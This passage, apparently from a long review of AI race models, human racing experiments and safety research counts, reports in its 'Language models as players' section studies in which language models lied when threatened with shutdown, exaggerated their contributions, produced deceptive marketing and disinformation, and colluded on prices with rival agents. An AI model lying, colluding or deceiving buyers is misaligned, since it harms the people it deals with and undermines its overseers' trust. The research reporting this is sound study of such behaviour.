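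If both teams had kept full safety, the leader would still have finished first and both teams would have had higher payoffs. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader would have received 1 instead of 0.4, and the rival 0.5 instead of 0.2.

The one-agent test gives an odd result here. At the end of the race the rival's safety is 0.2. If the leader went back to full safety and the rival changed nothing, the rival would win and the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 80%. But if the rival noticed, it could raise its own safety to just under 0.8 and still win, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 20%. Whether one team's restraint helps depends on whether its rivals can see it and respond by raising their own safety.

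### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also compared three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, not even its own; each team knows only its own; or everyone knows everything. Capabilities are random, with every value between 0 and a maximum, µ, equally likely. A high µ means that skill matters a lot and cutting corners gains little. These are the chances of disaster that their formulas give when µ is 2:

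| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every column here. When everyone knows everything, this is because the top two teams are usually closer together. Their average gap is µ/(n + 1) for n teams, so it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. When nobody knows anything, a team cuts safety until the better chance of winning balances the added risk of ruining a race it would have won anyway. With five teams, it would have won only a fifth of the time, so that risk matters less to it. The team therefore chooses s = µ/(en), capped at full safety.

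Information is dangerous because it lets teams learn that a race is close. A team that doesn't know its position chooses the same level of safety whether the race is close or not. If two bitter rivals know that the leader is ahead by only 0.02, the leader lowers its safety to 0.02.

Both results have exceptions. If skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the race slightly safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When skill matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer if each team knows every team's capability than if it knows only its own.

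Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, showed that the 2013 model's finding about information rests on two extreme assumptions, that the slightest lead guarantees victory and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Real projects also depend on luck. If a small lead only improves a team's odds of winning, cutting corners helps less, and most teams that learn they are far apart become more careful. Only teams that learn they are close still race to the bottom on safety. When luck matters enough, public knowledge of teams' capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge. Read on its own, the 2013 result would be an argument against making companies reveal what they have built.

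The finding about the number of competitors has held up better. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and finds that splitting an industry into more firms moves resources towards speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though each would expect to be worse off if it succeeded. They do so because refusing to race does not protect a firm from a disaster that a rival causes.

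However, a close race is not always the most dangerous kind. In the working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied two states that can wait to learn more before they use a risky technology. If the states are only moderately hostile, the one behind mostly waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, it gambles, and the risk falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare the state behind in this second case to a runner who is some way back and can win only by cutting a corner.

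### When racing is harmful and when it is not

In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (2019), Han, Pereira and Lenaerts objected that the model of Armstrong and colleagues leaves out how teams adapt over time and how rewards or penalties might change their behaviour. They proposed using evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whatever has worked well for others. In their basic model, a team chooses in each round whether to follow safety precautions, which slow it down and add costs.

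*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes when safe behaviour is best for the group from when it spreads. A simplified case with invented numbers shows why these conditions differ. Two careful companies share a market and earn 50 each. Hurrying raises the value of a company's products by half, but with probability p the company loses everything. A company that hurries alone takes the whole market and has expected earnings of 150(1 − p), while its careful rival gets nothing. If both hurry, each has expected earnings of 75(1 − p).

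If p is below a third, both companies are better off hurrying, and a rule against it would only slow useful work. If p is between a third and two thirds, each company gains by hurrying whatever the other does, yet both would earn more if both were careful. A binding rule is most clearly needed in this range. If p is above two thirds, a company with a careful rival does best to be careful too.

According to *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), the length of a race also affects what determines whether private and collective interests conflict. In a short race it is the risk of disaster, while in a long race it is the chance that companies ignoring precautions are caught. Which behaviour is better for the group can also differ between short and long races. These findings help correct accounts of structural risk that treat every race as a race to the bottom.

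### Slowing down without an agreement

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) asked whether companies that can observe and respond to each other might slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment, and safety research advances at a steady pace below the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays level with safety research or behind it. Once that firm gets ahead, there is a constant risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Racing means always going at top speed, and pacing means keeping level with safety research.

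The result depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters strike while a firm is ahead of safety research. In one of their examples, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and safety research moves at half the top speed. A firm that races instead of pacing therefore moves faster by 0.5. If both firms do this, the gain in growth is 0.5 × (2 − 1), or 0.5. If the rival is racing in any case, a firm that joins it instead of pacing gains 0.5 × 2, or 1. These two gains are the boundaries between three outcomes:

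| Hazard | What self-interested firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

In the middle range, both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case with a hazard of 0.9, in which the leader slows until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, a small loss but enough to deter a profit-maximising firm from slowing down.

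Firms stop racing when the hazard is high enough, but the hazards at which they keep racing are low only compared with the profits from racing. At a hazard of 0.4, which is in that range, the chance of getting through five units of time without a disaster is about 14%. The firms also count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some account of the harm to everyone else. Even when the hazard is high, the leader keeps going if safety research is already so far behind that waiting for it would cost too much.

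Each firm also has to see what the other is doing. If a firm can develop new models internally and reveal them only later, it can break away unnoticed and build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing then survives only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies as one way to shorten it.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), is less encouraging about transparency. In its model, a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. With little trust, both firms race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate trust, detecting a rival's stop somewhat faster can make things worse, because each firm is tempted to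 wait for the other to stop first. That temptation disappears only when detection is very fast.

So a government that wants companies to reveal more can't rely on the models for a general answer about whether openness helps. Openness hurts if it shows two bitter rivals that they are nearly level in a race that a tiny lead decides, but it helps if it lets each company check that the other has slowed down.

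### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. Gan models three companies during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time to build up before the most dangerous stages.

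If the companies race, the period takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If a common rule sets the same research share for all three, chosen to be best for them jointly, the period takes 69 months and the chance is 6%. But this rule is close to a ban, since each company would use only 0.06% of its computing power for capability research, compared with 50% in the race. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

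The companies race for two reasons. A company that arrives early is more likely to win the commercial prize. Speeding up also endangers all three companies, but the one that does it counts only its own third of the loss. Gan calls this second reason the hazard externality.

Under a common rule, a company accepts another month of delay only if that month removes a cumulative hazard of at least 0.0025, or 0.25%, which just offsets the loss from waiting. Sharing the hazard among three companies raises that requirement by 0.5 percentage points, and the contest between them raises it by another 7.5. A racing company therefore waits only if a month removes about 8.3%, some 33 times as much as the common rule requires.

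The contest's share of the actual increase in risk depends on which change Gan makes first, even though that result makes the contest look like nearly the whole explanation. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule. If Gan first makes each company count all the hazard it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the hazard acts as though every benefit of speed, including the prize, were three times as large.

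| | 75% chance of catastrophe when racing | 25% chance when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance under the common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Contest's share of the gap, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

On average, the contest has a larger effect than the shared hazard in the more dangerous case and a smaller effect in the less dangerous one. This matters because spreading the prize more evenly would weaken the contest, but the companies would still care too little about the harm they do to each other.

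Gan also calculates what would happen if only one company slowed to the level of the common rule. The others would slow as well, from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule achieves when it binds every company. Roughly 14 of the 18 percentage points come from the hazard that the cautious company no longer creates (a calculation from Gan's figures), and the rivals would still create most of the danger.

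Adding competitors sharply raises the chance of catastrophe when racing, which is 53% with two companies instead of three and 81% with four or five. Publishing every discovery immediately would slow the companies to the pace of the common rule, since nobody could get ahead and each company's research would move everyone towards the danger. Gan admits that real open-source releases fall short of this because they come late, companies keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read them too.

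Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up. The accord's audits could still reduce the danger by making companies do more safety work. If all of them raised the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But the companies would also race harder, and under a common rule the same safety effort would lower the chance to 4%. The model does not cover how well the audits would work.

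### When better safety techniques buy more speed

If researchers make AI safer, companies may use some of the improvement to take more risk. Economists call this risk compensation. The classic study, by Sam Peltzman in 1975, concluded that drivers had largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. In AI, risk compensation would reduce the value of the technical research that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called for.

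It can happen without any competitor. *Notes on risk compensation* considers a single AI lab that chooses how capable a system to deploy. Suppose that S is the amount of safety work others have done, C is the capability the lab chooses, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), where e is now the constant 2.718. The lab values catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + 1, so survival is worth 1 without AI and more with a more capable system. The lab does best by choosing C = S − 1. Suppose also that capability beyond 2 adds no benefit.

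| Safety work | Capability the lab chooses | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 3 | 2 | 51% |
| 4 | 2 | 61% |
| 8 | 2 | 78% |
| 20 | 2 | 90% |

At first, safety work makes a catastrophe more likely, because it leads the lab to deploy something it otherwise wouldn't. After the lab reaches the limit, it can't use further safety improvements to gain capability, so they all reduce the danger. Aircraft probably followed this path. Hardly anyone would fly if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, so early improvements led to more crashes. Later ones made each flight much safer, because passengers gain little from reckless flying.

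Competition can strengthen the temptation. Robert Trager, a political scientist, and several co-authors have studied this effect in a series of models, one of which is publicly available as the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022). *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, which helped build the app, describes a hypothetical breakthrough that makes most AI systems cheap to align. Every company adopts it, but a few years later the deployed systems are as risky as before, because the companies have used the breakthrough to build more capable systems than they would have dared to release without it.

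The same limit on capability determines how much of a safety improvement's benefit remains. If companies already build the most capable systems they can, a safety technique can't lead them to build more capable ones, so the whole benefit remains. This implies, oddly, that small safety improvements do the most good when companies are reckless. Stafford and colleagues found much the same about hostile states. The more hostile the states, the sooner further safety research starts to reduce the total risk, because they are already willing to use dangerous versions. Among less hostile states, a small improvement may be just enough to make one of them take the risk, so only a larger improvement does good.

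*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models what happens when computing power gets cheaper and companies can afford more of both safety and performance. Whether this makes a disaster less likely depends on the "safety tax", or how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. In one case, safety and performance each rise with the square root of the computing power a company spends on them. If, at a given level of safety, the company's odds of avoiding a disaster fall in proportion to the square of performance, doubling both budgets reduces those odds by about 29%. If they fall only in proportion to the square root, the same doubling improves them by about 19%. The safety tax may be small where customers insist on safety, as buyers of self-driving cars probably do.

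Their paper also shows how subsidizing one company, a sensible-looking policy, could go wrong. A very large subsidy would make the outcome as safe as desired, because the company could win easily and still spend heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy may only narrow the gap between two rivals and make them race harder. A government that gave the very large subsidy would be choosing the winner, which has dangers that the model leaves out.

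Technical research still helps a lot in some of these models. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies kept to the same speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Across Gan's cases with more productive research, the speedup cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety research can even discourage racing. If it moved at 0.8 of the firms' top speed instead of 0.5, the boundaries in the earlier example would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. Firms facing a constant hazard of 0.9 would then have no reason to race, because they gain less by running ahead of safety research when it moves quickly. But research that only made it less dangerous to be ahead would lower the hazard, which favours racing. It may therefore matter whether a technique lets developers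 establish that a more capable system is safe, or only limits the damage when they release one without knowing whether it is safe.

This weakens the argument, which Hendrycks and colleagues made in 2021, that making safety easier to achieve relieves competitive pressure by itself, but it doesn't justify abandoning technical research on the grounds that companies will waste it. Better safety techniques make it easier for companies to be safe, but also to take further risks. The size of the second effect in AI is unknown. *Notes on risk compensation* leaves the question open. It suggests that training models on human feedback may have made labs comfortable with releasing more capable ones, but this is a guess.

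### How much the assumptions decide

Gan's model assumes that companies race, so it cannot be evidence that competition causes racing. Gan sets the companies' research share at 50% and then chooses the contest strength that makes this share rational. Gan acknowledges this and concludes only that, with a danger this large, impatience and shared hazard alone would not make companies go so fast, so there must be another cause.

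Competition need not be the reason companies move at the assumed speed. The companies in the model know how dangerous AI is, whereas real executives may think it much safer than it is. When the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, no level of competition fits the assumed speed, presumably because impatience and shared risk would then make companies go at least that fast even without a prize for winning. Gan mentions surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. The comparison is rough because those figures are not for a takeoff at full speed, but an executive who believed them might move that fast even without rivals.

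The main inputs are also judgments. The 75% chance and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls the results illustrative. The model leaves out what companies earn from customers during the race and fixes each company's research share throughout, so no company can slow down in response to a warning.

Whether a model predicts a race or a pause can depend on the payoffs it assumes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that either accept a moratorium or race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if a country wins by racing. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Suppose two countries are equally capable, a catastrophe is worth 0, and racing while the other country pauses raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80% (the 80% is invented for this example).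 If W is 1, so that the loser gets nothing, a country expects 0.68 from racing and 0.50 from joining the moratorium. If W is 0.2, it expects 0.84 from racing and 0.90 from joining. In this example, racing has the higher expected value only when W is above 0.4.

Nobody knows W for advanced AI. A government that expects the first such system to bring lasting dominance will think it is in a race, while one that expects rivals to catch up within a year may see a reason to wait, even if both agree about the danger. Beliefs about the prize therefore matter as much as the prize itself, and a model can only take them as given. Experiments can at least show what people do when the payoffs are known, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put volunteers in a simplified race of this kind.

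## What experiments on racing found

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid volunteers to run imaginary companies racing for "technological supremacy", and reported the results in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Their data supported none of the main hypotheses they had preregistered (put on record before collecting any data). The finding in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, comes from analyses they chose afterwards.

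### The game

Each volunteer played against one rival. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it one and a half. The two choices also set each player's pay for the round, in points worth 2p each:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You choose Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| You choose Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

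The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, which gives nine rounds on average. The player who had taken more steps won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. A winner, but not a player who came second, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

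Three rounds might go like this:

| Round | A chooses | B chooses | A's pay | B's pay | Steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 3 to 2.5 |
| 3 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 4 to 3.5 |

If the race ended here, A would win with 105.4 points. With a maximum risk of 60%, A would have a 40% chance of losing them all, because A chose Unsafe in two of the three rounds. B would be certain to keep 3.6 points.

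A lead of half a step is enough to win, so a single Unsafe move is very tempting. In a nine-round race where both players otherwise always choose Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once can expect about 103 points if the maximum risk is 60% and 99 if it is 90%. If both always choose Safe, they share the prize and each can expect 59 (calculated from the rules of the game). The maximum risk matters much more when both always choose Unsafe, since each can then expect 61 points at a maximum of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. At 10%, there is no dilemma, because both players do better by always choosing Unsafe than by always choosing Safe.

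### The preregistered results

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. After the first round, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The samples were big enough to probably reveal a large difference, but could have missed a small one.

They also expected players' attitudes to risk to predict Unsafe play. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. That choice did not significantly predict Unsafe play (p = 0.148, above the usual 0.05 threshold).

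The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than either of the other groups. (A caption in the paper reverses the direction of this difference.) But they ran this group separately, after the others had finished, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two. In regressions that control for nationality, age and sex, the level of risk has no significant effect.

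### Copying a rival and falling behind

The exploratory regressions use 2,888 decisions by 338 players, all from the second round onwards. A positive coefficient means players were more likely to choose Unsafe.

| | Ignoring the player's first move | Allowing for the first move | Preregistered model, with a baseline for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe last round | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
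| Each step the player is ahead | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

There is fairly good evidence that players copied their rivals. A coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8, so a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival played Safe would have a 65% chance after the rival played Unsafe. In the model that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the association is half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance.

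The evidence on falling behind is much weaker. Only one of the three coefficients passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, and each applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. For the other cases, the coefficients in the middle column add up to −0.078 if only the rival had chosen Unsafe, +0.170 if only the player had, and +0.205 if both had. So players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. The title "Falling behind drives unsafe development" overstates these results.

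Race position is also hard to separate from past behaviour, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that winners in these races chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. The paper also reports refitting the regression and getting almost identical coefficients. The refit used the same data, so it confirms the arithmetic but is not a second experiment.

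### The fitted model

Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model with four strategies. One always chooses Safe and one always chooses Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last move, with one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. A player switches from strategy B to strategy A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f_A − f_B))), where f is a strategy's earnings and β is how strongly players respond to earnings.

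With a β of 2, which makes players respond strongly to earnings, the model predicts Unsafe play of 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% at maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%, but real players' choices barely changed. The best fit has a β of 0.01, at which a player has a 52.5% chance of adopting a strategy that earns 10 points more. The model therefore fits mainly because its players are almost indifferent to earnings. It also has only three groups to fit, and its strategies came from regressions on the same data, so it shows that copying is compatible with what people did but doesn't test the idea independently.

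The model predicts so much caution at 90% for an odd reason. A player who opens with Safe and then copies an Unsafe rival stays half a step behind, loses, and so avoids the setback. Coming second would not protect anyone from an AI disaster that harmed everybody.

### No race without a rival

The experiment cannot show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every player had a competitor. Fernández Domingos and Han list this as a limitation. It is a serious one because Unsafe earns 1.4 points more in every round whatever the rival does, so even a player with no interest in winning would have a reason to choose it. Players in a proper control group would have the same choices and earn the same points per round, but they would play alone and win the 100 points by, for example, covering a set distance.

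The setback also affects only the winner, so the game leaves out externalities. Players might be more or less careful with a stranger's money than with their own.

### Experiments that changed the competition

Economists had already varied the amount of competition in simpler contests. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, gave 192 Norwegian students 100 points each in every one of 15 rounds and let them bet any number of those points on a lottery. A bet lost 80% of the time and otherwise paid out, usually at four times the stake. The student in each group with the most points then won a cash prize. The best strategy is always to bet nothing. In a group of four, a student who bets less than the others wins if all three lose, which happens 51% of the time, whereas the lottery pays out only 20% of the time.

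| Contest | Average bet | Share of bets at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | 17.8 | 63% |
| Four players | 36.7 | 28% |
| Four players, told the winner's total | 50.5 | 20% |

This is evidence that more competition causes more risk-taking, even when the risk doesn't help. Students also bet more after seeing a winner with a high total, much as players in the AI race copied an Unsafe rival. But in the first round, the only significant difference was between students with one opponent and students in groups of four who would be told the winner's total. The gaps widened later, as most students with one opponent worked out that they should bet nothing. Some of the effect may therefore come from slower learning in a more confusing contest rather than from competitive pressure.

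Spadoni and Potters (2018), in *The Effect of Competition on Risk Taking in Contests*, compared contests of two players with contests of eight, and varied how much a better performance improved the chance of winning. Players were most inclined to take extra risk in eight-player contests where performance strongly affected the chance of winning. Adding rivals may therefore have less effect on risk-taking where luck decides much of the outcome.

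Unlike these contests, the experiment in *Competition and Subsequent Risk-Taking Behaviour* (Filippin and Gioia, 2017) included a group without rivals. Pairs of students identified euro coins, and one student in each pair earned €8 and the other €2. In half the sessions the better performer got the €8, and in the rest the experimenters had assigned the amounts beforehand. Students who had competed were slightly more cautious in a later gamble, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, the experiment measured risk-taking after a contest, while a company in an AI race is still competing.

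Patent-race experiments, in which players pay for research to get ahead, mostly contradict the idea that falling behind makes people push harder. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) varied how much two rivals earned while they were level, from half the monopoly profit each down to nothing. Tougher competition made level rivals invest more and laggards invest less, especially when the game was likely to end soon. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* describes an experiment that assigned players their starting positions, so those positions did not depend on past behaviour. Tied players put in the most effort and followers the least.

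Laggards probably behave differently in the patent-race games because research costs them money, so those with poor prospects save it. In the AI race, choosing Unsafe earns a laggard extra, and the setback can only occur if the laggard catches up. A company that is behind might cut corners if that saves money, or hold back if catching up requires a large new investment. The patent-race results fit Dafoe's view that pressure is greatest when rivals are level.

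Some of these findings also hold outside the laboratory. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (2022) found that professional biathletes took greater risks when competition was more intense, as measured by the number of competitors and their relative standing. Like the laboratory participants, the biathletes were risking their own results.

### Language models as players

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same AI race. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33% and people at 56%. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. This was sensible because at the lowest risk, 10%, two Unsafe players do better than two Safe ones.

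Such results are weak evidence of how companies behave. Telling a model that its executive liked risk rather than avoided it raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. In separate tests, Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model, recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. GPT-5-nano's rate of Unsafe play was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, so extra rivals had no steady effect, although the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

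Other experiments changed the pressure on the models directly. In *Lying to Win* (2026), no model lied in a game when the instructions mentioned only winning and losing, but some did when threatened with shutdown. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) put models under extreme competitive pressure in debates, and they exaggerated their own contributions and attacked their peers, mostly on questions with no right answer. Mild rivalry seems to have little effect on these models. In the shutdown case, the threat may matter more than having a competitor.

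El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou attribute the deception to competition, but a monopolist could train a model to sell more and get the same result, so the finding looks at least as much like the bad-objective problem that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described in 2016.

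The most realistic setting is a simulated year in which models run rival vending machines. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 emails between the models and classed 12.6% as misaligned, mostly because they contained false claims. A model that had recently received such an email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. Falling revenue made no detectable difference. About a fifth of the misaligned emails involved collusion, such as proposals to fix prices, so in those cases the models were acting to avoid competition rather than win it. Li and colleagues also compared most of these models with the same models running a business alone. That comparison covered business results such as profit but not misalignment, and a model running alone has no competitors to send such emails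 to.

### What carries over to firms

The size of these effects does not carry over to companies. The volunteers in the AI race played for a £2 prize and had two minutes for each decision. A company has lawyers and could lose customers and its reputation, and its managers may have billions of dollars at stake. The contest finding that people take more risk as competition grows is more likely to carry over, since it held for both students and professional athletes.

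Copying may be the most useful finding for policy, if a better test confirms it. Players were also more likely to choose Safe after their rival did, so one company's caution might make its rivals more careful too, as in some of the formal models. But the volunteers saw each other's choices at the end of every round. If a company announces six months of safety testing, its rivals still have to guess how thorough the tests are.

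## What AI safety researchers have worked on

Some critics think AI safety researchers have mostly ignored competition as a possible cause of AI failures, and that the accident framing of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is partly to blame. Counts of published papers can show roughly how much work there has been on competition and on the incentives to deploy AI too early, but a low count wouldn't show that the 2016 paper was the cause.

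### One person and one machine

Critch and Krueger (2020) gave an early, detailed version of the complaint in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. Andrew Critch worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and David Krueger, then at the Université de Montréal, later wrote the post attacking the word "accident". They sort research by how many people delegate tasks and how many AI systems they delegate to. In single/single delegation, one person or one united group relies on one system. In multi/multi delegation, many people rely on many systems that affect each other. They wrote that much of the technical research cited as relevant to catastrophic AI risk dealt mainly with single/single delegation.

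They expected that a world with one well-behaved AI system would soon have many, run by people who disagree. Once a company can get one powerful system to do what it wants, it has a reason to sell copies, and rivals have a reason to build their own. Outsiders will want some control over the system, and its creators may fall out over how to use it.

Critch and Krueger argued that researchers should prepare for this now, because pessimism is most useful when it leads people to prevent the outcomes they fear. They did not predict whether optimism or pessimism would prove the better guide. An optimist could expect people to coordinate without new technical tools, as they did with the Montreal Protocol in 1987, 14 years after scientists found that CFCs damage the ozone layer. A pessimist could point to the flash crash of 2010, or to the First World War, when military tactics lagged behind weapons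 such as the machine gun.

Critch and Krueger mostly worried about what happens if research on single AI systems succeeds, whereas some critics say that such research crowds out other work. For example, engineers might find a way to make an AI negotiator serve its client faithfully, and a thousand companies might buy one. The companies would not have used these negotiators without the breakthrough, and nobody would have studied how a thousand of them affect a market. The problem resembles risk compensation, in which people take more risks when they feel safer. Critch and Krueger wanted single-system research to continue, with research on many systems keeping pace.

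The agenda they proposed still gives more attention to single/single delegation, which accounts for 12 of its 29 research directions, than to multi/multi, which accounts for four. They list each direction under the simplest case it helps with, which inflates the first figure. The four multi/multi directions are criteria for overseeing large amounts of computing power, AI that learns the unwritten rules of a society, protection against people modifying AI systems unsafely, and economic roles in which nobody gains by replacing a human with a machine. They also describe races between developers as a social condition that makes disaster more likely. One of the agenda's aims is for several parties to share control of a system, so that they have less reason to race to build separate ones.

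In the main story of Critch's 2021 essay "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like", automated companies use up resources that people need to live, although no machine has seized power and no company wanted this. Critch's later paper with Russell includes a similar story with a different ending. In the essay, Critch argued that such a process could reach the same end whichever companies or machines took part, so researchers should study the process as well as its participants.

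Paul Christiano, one of the 2016 paper's six authors, replied in the comments. He agreed that better coordination would help with almost any large risk and that some AI researchers should work on it, but he thought the story still depended on a failure of alignment. If the AI systems really served their owners, they would warn the owners that the economy was on course to kill them and help them negotiate a way out. On this view, getting each system to serve its user is still the most direct way to prevent the disaster.

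If Christiano is right, the field is roughly right to concentrate on single systems. Davidson later made a similar argument against gradual disempowerment. However, warnings don't always stop a race. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, two teams can know exactly how dangerous their choices are and still cut back on safety. Honest AI advisers would help most when rivals don't know the danger, and less when they understand it but don't trust each other.

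### Three counts

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which Silva wrote with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, reports the largest of three counts. Silva collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model sorted them into safety, ethics, reliability and everything else. A second, more detailed pass removed papers in which safety was only a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers. Safety's share of accepted papers grew from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook that of ethics.

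| Main subject | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (finding out how a model works inside) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Policy and governance | 21 | 1.0% |
| Multi-agent safety | 19 | 0.9% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 6 | 0.3% |
| All other subjects | 442 | 20.3% |

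A paper mainly about competition between developers would probably be listed under policy, strategy or multi-agent safety. Those three categories contain 46 papers, or 2.1% of the total, and most of them may well be about something else.

The methods are as lopsided as the subjects. Almost 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, while 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% audited a system. Researchers can't learn from a benchmark score why a company released a model when it did. Ethics researchers used deployment evidence and audits only slightly more often in absolute terms, at just under 5% each.

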